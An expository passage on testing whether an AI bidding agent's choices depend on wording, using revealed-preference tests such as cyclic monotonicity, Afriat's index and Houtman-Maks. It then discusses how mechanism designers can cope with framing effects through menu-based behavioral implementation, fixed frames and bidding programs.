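Cyclic monotonicity extends this to any number of observations and goods. If some of the agent's choices are arranged in a circle and each is repriced at the prices the agent faced for the next one, the total cost must be at least what the agent actually paid. Castillo and Freer (2021), in *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences*, prove that choices fit some quasi-linear utility function if and only if they meet this condition, even when prices include bulk discounts or taxes that vary with quantity. With a single slot, the test only needs to check that the agent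 never refuses a price lower than one it accepts. With several goods, it may need to check longer circles. The trader who paid a penny for each of three swaps and ended with the original apple broke the condition, though no two of the swaps conflict.

Suppose an agent buys an item at a price of 6 under wording A but refuses the same item at 4 under wording B. No single value fits both choices, because the first implies a value of at least 6 and the second a value of at most 4. If utility may depend on the wording, however, a value of 7 under A and 3 under B explains both. A test of frame-independence therefore has to pool the choices from all framings and check whether one value fits them all.

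It helps to check each framing separately before pooling the choices. If the choices fit a value within each framing but not when pooled, the framing is the likely cause. If they already conflict within one framing, the agent may be making slips, or its preferences may not be quasi-linear. Castillo and Freer give a general example of choices that fail cyclic monotonicity yet fit a broader utility function. A buyer with $100 might pay $6 for the slot and later, down to its last $5, refuse it at $4. It can rank every combination of slot and remaining money consistently and still have no single value for the slot. The agent should therefore have the same amount of money in every framing.

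Even when an agent's choices fail the test, the designer can still rank some options. Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond revealed preference*, count one option as unambiguously chosen over another if the agent never takes the second when the first is available. If a bidder accepts prices up to $9 under one wording but only up to $2 under another, it unambiguously chooses the slot at $2 over no slot, and no slot over the slot at $10. At prices from $3 to $9, its choices under the two wordings conflict.

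### Could the agent have failed?

A designer who asks this bidder only about $1 and $10 will find nothing wrong, because it says yes to $1 and no to $10 under both wordings. Some tests are worse, because no choices could fail them. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, illustrate this with a shopper who gets two budgets, one of which can buy everything the other can and more. Whatever the shopper picks, the two choices are consistent.

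*The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) introduced the usual check, which is to count how many simulated random choosers fail the test. The share that pass is the area in Selten's measure. For yes-or-no questions about prices, the designer can calculate that share exactly. The table assumes that the designer asks about the same prices in two wordings. The last column is for a bidder with a separate cut-off price in each wording, each equally likely to fall in any position.

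| Prices asked in each wording | Coin-tosser passes | Bidder with two unrelated cut-offs passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 33% |
| 3 | 6% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 9% |

The last column matters more because a vendor is unlikely to offer an agent that bids by tossing coins. With ten prices, a coin-tosser almost never passes the test, but one in eleven bidders whose bids depend on the wording still does.

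Andreoni and colleagues have a similar complaint about Bronars's method. Random choosers may fail often on budgets that would never reveal inconsistency in real people, whose choices lie elsewhere. One alternative is a bootstrap, which builds artificial subjects by drawing each choice from those that real subjects made on the same budget. The two methods can give very different results. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), 99.9% of random choosers failed the consistency test, but artificial subjects built from GPT's own answers failed only 7.9% to 26.3% of the time, depending on the type of decision. For the human subjects, the bootstrap failure rates were all above 95%. A low rate may mean that the budgets were badly placed, but it can also mean that the subjects were so alike that mixing their answers seldom produced a conflict.

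### Allowing for noise

An agent fails an exact test after a single slip, and language models often answer the same question differently on different runs. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) therefore generated every answer three times in each framing. Disagreement between runs of the same framing measures the noise, and only disagreement between framings beyond that level counts as a framing effect.

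The designer also has to decide in advance how large a framing effect to tolerate. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) compared how often models chose a safe option when the wording described lives saved and when it described lives lost, and set the limit for the difference at 10 percentage points. In its main comparison, 2 of 18 combinations of model and available information stayed within the limit, 10 exceeded it, and 6 were inconclusive. An inconclusive result should not count as a pass, because a model could then pass simply because very few trials were run.

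For an auction, the limit on framing effects should be set in money. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures the effect of a wording by the price difference that offsets it. Telling GPT-4o that 9 in 10 buyers keep a product, rather than that 1 in 10 return it, was worth 22.3% of the price, while changing "25%" to "1 in 4" was worth nothing. A designer can compare such a figure with the usual gap between the top two bids.

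The designer can also allow for mistakes by counting the fewest answers that must be ignored to make the rest consistent. The Houtman-Maks index is the share that remains. Forgiving more mistakes also lets more bad agents pass. With ten prices in two wordings, forgiving one answer raises the coin-tosser's chance of passing to only about 1 in 5,000, but it raises the chance for the bidder with two unrelated cut-offs from 9% to 26%. Forgiving two answers raises that bidder's chance to 40%. Castillo and Freer chose their threshold by simulation. They asked 65 students to choose among combinations of work and pay in 20 menus, and counted a student as maximizing some utility function if about 70% of the choices fitted one, because only 5% of 400,000 simulated random subjects did that well.

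#### Afriat's efficiency index

Economists most often use an index that Sydney Afriat proposed in 1973. To calculate it, they hypothetically shrink the shopper's budgets until the choices no longer contradict each other. The earlier shopper twice spent $10 on a basket of fruit when the other basket would have cost $8. If we treat each budget as slightly less than $8, the shopper couldn't have afforded the other basket either time, so neither purchase shows a preference between the two. The index is the largest share of the budgets that leaves no contradiction, here 0.8. Consistent choices score 1.

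Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, explain that a score of 0.9 means there is some utility function on which the shopper could never have saved materially more than 10% of a purchase's cost and been just as well off. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, prefers this reading to the common claim that such a shopper wastes 10% of their income, and doubts that the index can rank people by how rational they are. In his example, Alice follows one set of preferences in nine periods out of ten and another in the remaining period, while Bob switches between the same two sets every period. Both score 0.8 on this index, but on the Houtman-Maks index Alice scores 0.9 and Bob 0.5.

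There is also no agreed pass mark. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) report in *Are consumers rational?* that Hal Varian suggested 0.95 but admitted that his reasons were mainly sentimental. They calculate a pass mark for each shopper by reshuffling which mix of goods goes with which budget. If the shopper chose at random, the real data should score no better than most of the reshuffled versions.

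Afriat's index doesn't detect the inconsistency of an agent that buys at $6 and refuses at $4. Suppose the agent has $10 each time. When it buys at $6, it chooses the slot and $4 over keeping $10. If we shrink the budget by even a cent, the agent can no longer afford to keep $10, so we can't infer from the purchase that it prefers the slot and $4. This removes the contradiction, so the index is 1, a perfect score.

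A measure in money works better here. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, ask how much money a trader who knew the agent's plans could extract. The trader buys the slot for 4 when the agent refuses it at that price, sells it to the agent for 6, and gains 2. They prove that this amount always equals the least utility that an agent with quasi-linear utility can have wasted. An agent that values the slot at 5 overpays by 1 when it buys at 6 and misses a gain of 1 when it refuses at 4, for a total loss of 2. If it values the slot at 8, buying at 6 is fine, but it loses 4 by refusing at 4.

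### Changed preferences or mistakes?

The bidder that bids 7 in a second-price auction under wording A and 3 under wording B may want the slot less under B. Or it may value the slot at 7 under both wordings but think B describes a first-price auction, and bid low to get a bargain. We can't tell from the bids alone which explanation is correct.

The agent that buys at 6 and refuses at 4 could likewise have a steady value of 5 and be reacting to old prices. It would buy at 6 because it still believes the price is 4, and later refuse at 4 because it believes the price is 6. Lanier and colleagues show that, with enough data, an analyst can recover a shopper's true utility function from mistakes of this kind, but only by assuming that the mistaken prices follow the same distribution as the real ones. Some such assumption is needed because, as Echenique remarks, sufficiently unstable preferences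 or sufficiently large mistakes can fit any data. A vendor who blames mistakes should therefore say beforehand which mistakes the agent makes and when.

The difference matters to the designer because a confused bidder still has a value that the auction should reveal. The designer cannot tell the two kinds of bidder apart from their choices under the two framings alone, but some further evidence can help.

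One kind is a choice that is wrong whatever the slot is worth. For example, the experimenter can tell the bidder under wording B that its rival has already bid 5, and offer it a penny to bid 8 instead of 6. Either bid wins at a price of 5, so a bidder that understands the rules takes the penny, whether its value is 3 or 7. A bidder that refuses probably thinks it will have to pay 8. A change in how much it values the slot cannot explain the refusal, though a dislike of high bids could.

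Another test is to explain the rule and see whether the bid changes. If the designer explains that the bid decides who wins but not what the winner pays, and the bid under B rises from 3 to 7, the low bid was probably a mistake. If the bidder can say correctly what it would pay in several cases and still bids 3, a difference in preferences becomes more plausible. However, the explanation also changes the wording, and a language model may take it as a hint about the expected answer. The designer should therefore state facts without recommending a bid, and give other copies of the agent an equally long text with no information about the rule.

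Zhu and colleagues found that laying out the possible payoffs roughly halved their models' errors, but prompting the models to plan ahead or think about rivals' beliefs made play worse overall. When the models' bids improved, the plans they wrote beforehand did not show a matching gain in understanding, so a sensible-sounding plan is weak evidence that an agent understands the rules.

### Assigned values and the agent's own

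Experimenters can avoid much of this ambiguity by assigning each bidder a value for the item. In experiments with people, the winner typically receives that value minus the price in cash, so anyone who wants money has a reason to treat the item as worth that amount. Shah and colleagues adapted the method to language models by assigning each model a value and telling it to maximize expected profit. In a second-price auction, any bid that differs from the assigned value is then an error. To compare auction formats, they divide the average error by the average bid that theory predicts.

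The assigned-value test measures how well an agent pursues a payoff that somebody else has given it. An agent may bid $10 in every format when its instructions say the slot is worth $10. But when it has to decide for itself what the slot is worth to a florist, it may accept prices up to $9 under one wording and up to $2 under another. The test can't detect this inconsistency because it doesn't require the agent to judge the slot's value. An agent can also fail the test because it misunderstands auctions, even if its own valuations are consistent.

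The right test depends on the agent's job. If customers type in the value themselves, a test that assigns the agent a value reproduces the real task. If the agent has to work out the value, the designer should describe the customer without giving the number, and infer the value from the agent's answers to posted prices under several wordings. The designer then checks whether one value fits all the answers, because there is no correct bid to compare them with.

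Running both tests on the same agent helps to tell changing values from confusion about the rules. Suppose the agent bids its assigned value correctly under wording B, but the value it works out for the florist drops whenever the rules use that wording. It evidently understands the rules under B, so the drop probably doesn't come from misreading them. The agent may be estimating the florist's needs badly under that wording, or it may care less about getting the slot, and we can't tell which from its answers about prices.

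## What a designer can do when framing changes choices

A designer can still include an agent whose choices depend on framing, but has to give up some of the standard theory. How much depends on what the agent reacts to. If it ignores wording and procedure and reacts only to options it doesn't choose, the revelation principle may hold unchanged.

### When only unchosen options matter

A direct mechanism drops the options that nobody takes, which is harmless under contraction consistency and sometimes without it. Saran worked out for which menu-dependent preferences, meaning preferences that can change with the other options on offer, the revelation principle holds. Barlo and Dalkıran (2022), in *Behavioral Implementation under Incomplete Information*, restate one of his results in a form that a designer can check:

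- Some mechanism can give every type of participant its intended option if there is a menu that contains all the intended options, and possibly others, from which every type picks its own.
- The direct mechanism can do this only if every type also picks its own from a menu of the intended options and nothing else.

The revelation principle fails when the first condition holds and the second doesn't. Saran shows that this can happen with minimax regret, a rule for choosing under uncertainty that the statistician L. J. Savage proposed in 1951. An agent's regret is the best profit it could have made, given how things turned out, minus the profit it made. An agent following the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

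Suppose a publisher offers three advertising contracts. The profit from each depends on whether the publisher's other customer is a shop or a chain, which the agent doesn't know.

| Contract | Profit if shop | Profit if chain | Largest regret, all three on offer | Largest regret, only a and b on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| b | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 12 | 10 | not on offer |

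With all three contracts on offer, the best available profits in the two cases are 10 and 12. Contract b earns 6 and 8 less, so its largest regret is 8. This is the smallest of the three contracts' largest regrets, so the agent picks b. Without c, the best available profit if the other customer is a chain drops from 12 to 4. The largest regret is then 4 for a and 6 for b, so the agent picks a.

Now suppose the publisher also serves agents of a second type, who maximize expected profit and think a shop is three times as likely as a chain. They value contract a at 7.50, b at 4 and c at 3, so they pick a. In a direct mechanism, each agent reports its type and receives b if it reports minimizing regret, or a if it reports maximizing expected profit. Neither type picks c, so only a and b are on offer. The regret-minimizing agent now prefers a, and gets it by claiming to be the other type.

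The publisher can prevent this by leaving c on the list, but only if c's profits are in the right range. If c pays nothing with a shop and y with a chain, the regret-minimizing agent picks b only when y is between 6 and 14. The agent picks a when y is below 6 and c when y is above 14. To set y within the right range, the publisher has to know the agent's profits from every contract.

Such a repair is sometimes unnecessary. If b's payoff with a shop were 7 instead of 4, the agent would pick b from both lists, and the direct mechanism would work even though minimax regret violates contraction consistency in general. A designer therefore only has to test what each type chooses from the menu that the direct mechanism would leave it, not from every possible menu. The result applies only to that particular assignment of options to types.

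In *The Revelation Principle without Rational Expectations*, Rubbini (2024) asks the same question about theories of how people play. He proves that the revelation principle holds if a theory's predictions survive three changes to a mechanism: renaming messages, duplicating messages that participants use, and deleting messages that nobody uses. The predictions of the usual Bayesian equilibrium survive all three, as do those of cursed equilibrium, in which bidders underestimate how much rivals' bids depend on what the rivals know. A designer can therefore still use a direct mechanism when bidders misjudge their rivals in this way.

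Deleting unused messages causes problems in some models where each bidder responds to an imagined bidder who thinks one fewer step ahead, down to a naive one. Even if nobody plays as the naive bidder does, deleting the naive bidder's messages removes the other bidders' reason for playing as they do.

### Designing from choices instead of rankings

If the revelation principle fails, a designer can stop assuming that participants have rankings. In his work on behavioral implementation, de Clippel describes each participant by a choice function, which specifies what the participant would choose from every menu. This rules out only choosing different things from the same menu, so the designer has to allow for far more kinds of participant. With four options, there are 24 strict rankings and 20,736 choice functions.

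In this setting, a set of messages is an equilibrium if each participant would pick the resulting outcome from the menu that the others' messages leave open to it. De Clippel assumes that participants know each other's choice functions but the designer doesn't. Suppose the designer wants outcome x when the participants have certain choice functions, and some mechanism delivers it. Two things follow:

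1. Each participant faces some menu in equilibrium and picks x from it.
2. If the participants had different choice functions but would all still pick x from those menus, the same messages would still be an equilibrium. The designer must therefore want x in that case too.

The designer can achieve a goal only if there are menus with both properties. With three or more participants, such menus are sufficient if the designer also wants every option that all but one of the participants would pick from the full list.

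#### What becomes impossible

This condition rules out a natural definition of efficiency, under which an outcome x is efficient unless there is another outcome y that everyone unambiguously chooses over x. Bernheim and Rangel say that a person unambiguously chooses y over x if they never choose x when y is available.

Suppose a group has to choose a letter of the alphabet. Everyone picks the earliest letter on any menu, except that Ann picks z from any two-letter menu that includes it. No letter is unambiguously better than z for Ann, so z counts as efficient. A mechanism that can produce every efficient outcome must have an equilibrium that leads to z. The other members never pick z when anything else is available, so in that equilibrium their menus can contain only z. Ann's menu can contain at most one other letter, say m.

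Now suppose Ann picks b over z, and her other choices stay the same. Everyone then unambiguously chooses b over z, so z is no longer efficient. But Ann still picks z over m, so the old messages remain an equilibrium and produce z.

De Clippel proposes another definition that avoids this. An outcome is efficient if the designer could give each participant a menu from which they would pick it, and these menus together cover all the options. The letter z fails because the menus from which participants would pick it cover at most two letters. This definition agrees with the ordinary one when everyone has a consistent ranking, and it can be implemented whatever the participants' choice functions are.

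Dropping the assumption of rankings doesn't help designers avoid dictatorship either. De Clippel considers rules that always pick a single efficient outcome, with at least three outcomes possible. If any three of these can be a participant's first, second and third choices, one participant gets their favourite whenever they have one. This is only slightly more permissive than the result for consistent rankings. For example, a hiring committee could let Bob decide if Ann is prone to the attraction effect, where a weak candidate makes a similar but stronger one look better, and let Ann decide otherwise.

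#### What a known bias allows

A designer who knows which bias the participants have can do better. Suppose each participant reads down a numbered list and stops as soon as the next option is worse than the current one. Carla's utilities for options 1 to 4 are 1, 3, 2 and 9. She picks option 2, because option 3 is worse. If somebody deletes option 3, she reads on and picks option 4, so her choices violate contraction consistency.

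This group still has a strategy-proof rule, in which everyone names an option and the lowest-numbered one wins. If the lowest number the others name is 3, Carla can get any of the first three options. She would pick option 2 from those, and she gets it by naming it. If someone else names option 1, that option wins whatever Carla does, so naming option 2 does no harm. The rule gives Carla what she would pick from the options she can get, although she would like option 4 much better.

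De Clippel's other example concerns temptation. Three people who want to eat well in the long run rank salad first, then pizza, then a burger, but they find these tempting in the opposite order. Each can resist only one option more tempting than the one they choose. From the full menu they pick pizza, because choosing salad would require resisting both pizza and the burger.

The designer can fix this by putting each person in charge of one lunch. Everyone states a whole number, and the lunch with the highest number wins. If pizza is winning, the person in charge of salad can get only pizza or salad. With only one temptation to resist, this person states a higher number and salad wins.

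However, *Behavioral strong implementation* (Hayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2023) proves that no mechanism can guarantee the salad if people can agree to change their messages together. The three can jointly get any lunch, so they face the full menu again and give in. A designer who relies on small menus therefore also has to stop participants from coordinating.

#### When participants know only their own type

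Bidders in an auction usually don't know each other's preferences. Barlo and Dalkıran extend the approach to this case by looking at what a participant chooses while still uncertain about the others. The designer again has to find suitable menus, which must now meet two further requirements. A participant's menu can't depend on the participant's type, because every type can send the same messages. And for every joint pattern of misreporting that would lead to an unwanted result, at least one participant of some type must choose not to go along.

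*Ex-post Behavioral Implementation* (Barlo and Dalkıran, 2026) illustrates the second requirement with a company that has managers in two countries. Each manager knows only whether their own market is good or bad. Headquarters wants to expand if both markets are good, contract if both are bad, and be cautious otherwise, and the managers agree with these aims. If both managers always report "bad", the company always contracts. But when both markets are good, either manager could report "good" instead and make the company cautious, which they prefer to contraction, so always reporting "bad" is not an equilibrium.

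The managers in this example don't need beliefs about each other, because reporting truthfully is best for each of them in every combination of markets, as long as the other manager is truthful. Barlo and Dalkıran show that a designer can't generally combine this property with full efficiency, and has to settle for efficiency among the rules that participants have no incentive to undermine.

They also point out that an agent can choose inconsistently under uncertainty even if it chooses consistently under certainty. The regret-minimizing agent is an example. If the publisher tells it that the other customer is a shop, it takes whichever listed contract pays most, and removing the other contracts doesn't change its choice. Giving an agent more information before it chooses may therefore be simpler than designing around its regret.

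The general mechanisms are impractical. In the one Barlo and Dalkıran (2022) use for their main result, each participant reports a goal for the whole group, its own type, a plan listing an outcome for every combination of the others' types, a single outcome and a number. This mechanism shows that a solution exists, but it is too complicated to use for selling advertising.

### Fixing the frame

When wording or procedure changes an agent's choices, a designer can fix one frame, meaning one wording and one procedure, as part of the mechanism. A bidder that bids 7 under wording A and 3 under wording B has a usable value of 7 as long as the designer always uses A. De Clippel notes that his results still hold once the designer has fixed a frame. A choice of several frames makes more goals achievable. But the frame can't depend on the participants' private information, because they have to know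 the rules before they play.

Every conclusion then holds only for that frame. Suppose a rival values the slot at 5 under both wordings. Under A, the bidder wins and pays 5. Under B, the rival wins and pays 3. Each auction gives the slot to whoever values it more under the wording used, so the designer can't use efficiency to choose between the wordings. With an AI bidder, the designer may not control the frame, because the vendor's software can rewrite the instructions before they reach the model.

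#### Frames that sellers choose for profit

A seller who can choose the frame will probably choose the profitable one. Salant and Siegel (2018), in *Contracts with Framing*, study a seller whose framing temporarily changes how buyers evaluate products. The buyers can cancel once the effect wears off, which limits how much the seller can earn from framing. If the seller knows that a slot is worth $7 to a buyer, a frame that makes it look worth $9 doesn't help, because the buyer would agree to pay $9 and then cancel.

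In an abstract for Caltech's *Bray Theory Workshop*, they add that framing can raise profit when buyers have private information. Say a publisher sells two packages to two kinds of customer and can't tell them apart:

| Customer | Value of Small | Value of Large |
|---|---|---|
| shop | $6 | $7 |
| chain | $9 | $14 |

The publisher charges $6 for Small, which would leave a chain with a gain of $3. Large is worth $14 to the chain, so the publisher can charge at most $11 for it before the chain prefers Small. A frame that makes Large look worth $2 more raises that limit to $13. When the effect wears off, a chain that can cancel but can't switch to Small keeps Large, because it is still worth $1 more than the chain paid. A stronger frame could raise the price by only one more dollar, because the chain would cancel at any price above $14.

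The publisher's extra $2 comes from the chain, but framing can also change the total gains from trade. Salant and Siegel find that framing, if it isn't too strong, reduces total welfare in regulated markets where all buyers are alike, but increases it where buyers differ and few have a low willingness to pay.

A seller can go further by changing the frame partway through. *Screening with Frames* (Ostrizek and Shishkin, 2022) considers a buyer who moves through several stages, each with its own frame, and foresees how later frames will affect their choices. The seller needs only three stages to achieve anything possible this way, using the strongest frame, the second strongest, and the strongest again. The seller also needs decoy contracts that nobody ends up choosing. A buyer who pretended to be another type would reach a stage where the decoy looks tempting. The buyer doesn't pretend because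 they foresee this and dislike the decoy now.

#### Frames that don't work as planned

These models assume that the seller knows how each frame changes choices. Behavioural economists had proposed that employees work harder if they receive a bonus in advance and have to return it when they miss a target. *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank, 2025) tested this by randomly choosing which of 294 car dealerships got their sales bonuses in advance. The estimates are somewhat imprecise, but they strongly suggest that advance payment did substantial harm. One possible reason is that it increased the incentive to game the targets.

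Bodoh-Creed, Hickman and colleagues (2026), in *Salience and (Non-)Buyer's Remorse*, estimate that the best subscription prices would bring substantial gains over a constant price per unit. But those gains are highly sensitive to whether customers depart from the choices that would have turned out best for them.

### Adding honesty or intentions to the outcome

A designer who knows why the framing matters can include the reason in the outcome space. For example, an agent may dislike lying, and whether a message is a lie depends on what the form asks. This agent can therefore respond to wording for a reason that is easy to state.

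The first-price bidder from earlier believes the rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. If the bidder values the item at 10, its best bid is 5, which earns 2.50 on average. If it values the item at 5, its best bid is 2.50, which earns about 0.63. Bidding the full value earns nothing in either case.

Now suppose the form reads "What is the slot worth to you?", and a false answer causes the bidder discomfort equivalent to losing 2. A bidder with a value of 10 still answers 5, because lying earns 2.50. A bidder with a value of 5 answers truthfully, because lying would earn only 0.63. The seller can't tell them apart because both answer 5. Without the discomfort, an answer of 5 could only have come from a bidder with a value of 10.

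An aversion to lying also undermines the revelation principle, because a direct mechanism turns bids into statements about preferences. Rubbini mentions a preference for telling the truth as a possible exception to the condition that renaming messages should change nothing. This preference does no harm in a second-price auction, because the truthful bid is already the best one. A designer who knows that bidders have this preference can therefore choose a format in which the truthful bid is also the most profitable.

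Economists have also studied a much weaker preference for honesty. Hayashi and colleagues explain that a partially honest participant prefers the truth only when it doesn't lead to a worse outcome than a lie. This assumption is a small one, since it affects only choices between messages that are otherwise equally good. It also justifies the usual assumption that indifferent participants tell the truth.

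#### What the other side could have done

Accounting for intentions requires a larger addition. Suppose a publisher could charge a florist $12 or $9 and charges $9. The florist writes a favourable review, which takes $3 worth of effort but gives her $4 worth of satisfaction from returning a kindness. A direct mechanism would drop the $12 price if the publisher never charges it. Charging $9 would then no longer be a kindness, so the florist wouldn't write the review.

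The $12 price affects the florist even though nobody pays it, like contract c in the regret example. According to Barlo and Dalkıran, Felix Bierbrauer and Nick Netzer noted in 2016 that the revelation principle fails when people care about intentions in this way. The florist's preferences can be described accurately only if the outcome includes what the publisher could have charged as well as what it did charge. The designer then has to know how participants interpret every option that others turned down.

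#### What each addition costs

Each addition makes the claim about the agent easier to satisfy. In the earlier test, which asks about the prices from $1 to $10 under wordings A and B, the number of patterns that fit depends on what the vendor says about the wording:

| Claimed effect of wording B | Patterns that fit |
|---|---|
| none | 11 |
| lowers the agent's value by exactly $2 | 13 |
| lowers it by anything up to $2 | 30 |
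| changes it in any way | 121 |

A vendor's claim keeps much of its content if the vendor names the framing effect and states a limit on its size. The designer can also use that limit to infer choices under A from choices under B. If B lowers the agent's value by at most $2, an agent that accepts a price of $8 under B will also accept it under A, and one that refuses $8 under B will refuse $10 under A. Without a limit on the effect, the designer can infer nothing about A from answers under B.

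The feature should also apply beyond the test that prompted it. If a vendor attributes its agent's low bids on one form to a dislike of stating large numbers, the agent should bid higher in a clock auction, where it states no number. A feature that explains only the answers already collected has as little predictive value as utility over full histories.

### Letting a program do the bidding

The designer can also have the agent report one number, its value for the slot, to a fixed program that bids on the agent's behalf. The program submits that number in a sealed second-price auction, stays in a clock auction until the price reaches that number, and accepts any posted price below it. The program will pass every framing test because it always ranks allocations and payments by the reported value minus the price.

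This prevents the agent from dropping out of a clock auction too early or confusing one format with another halfway through. But the agent still has to report a value, and an agent that accepts prices up to $9 under one wording and only up to $2 under another may report $9 or $2 depending on the form's wording.

Suppose the slot is worth $6 to the florist, and the highest rival bid is $4 half the time and $8 the other half. A program with the correct value buys at $4 and refuses at $8, earning her $1 per auction on average. A program with a value of $9 buys at both prices, gaining $2 at $4 and losing $2 at $8, so it earns nothing on average. A program with a value of $2 never buys, so it also earns nothing. The last two programs are consistent, but each keeps making the same mistake.

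Reporting can even be harder for the agent than bidding. If a program stays in a clock auction on the agent's behalf, the agent only submits a report, as it would in a sealed auction. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, Gemma 3 27B was far more accurate in clock auctions than in sealed ones, so reporting would have given it the harder task.

The agent may also misunderstand the program. Suppose the program enters the first-price auction described above and bids half the reported value. An agent with a value of 10 should report 10, and the program will bid 5. If the agent thinks the program bids the full reported value, it reports 5 to leave itself a profit, and the program bids 2.50. The agent's average profit then drops from 2.50 to about 1.88.

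If the agent reacts only to unchosen options, a program can work as long as those options stay available. De Clippel proves this with a mechanism that accepts either a report of the participant's type or one of the original mechanism's unused messages. If the participant reports a type, the mechanism plays the message that type would have sent. The unused messages serve as decoys, so the participant's menu stays the same. The proof assumes that choices depend only on the menu, so it does not apply when wording also affects them.

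#### Choosing the question

A program helps because the designer has only one question to word carefully and test. If different wordings produce different values, the customer or the designer can decide beforehand how to combine them. When the answers are $9 and $2, a program that bids $2 never pays a price that the agent would refuse under either wording, but it misses every slot that costs between $2 and $9. A program that bids $9 gets those slots but may overpay. The right bid depends on which mistake is worse for the customer, which can't be determined from the agent's answers.

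Asking for less information can avoid the conflict. Rubbini shows that a designer doesn't need to distinguish between values that lead to the same result. In his example, bidders may value an object at $0, $50 or $100, and an auctioneer who won't sell below $51 can ask whether it is worth more than $50. Similarly, a publisher that never sells a slot for less than $10 can ask the agent whether the slot is worth more than $10. The agent with cut-offs of $9 and $2 says no under both wordings. But if two bidders say yes, the publisher doesn't know which values the slot more, and may sell it to the one who would pay $11 instead of the one who would pay $30.
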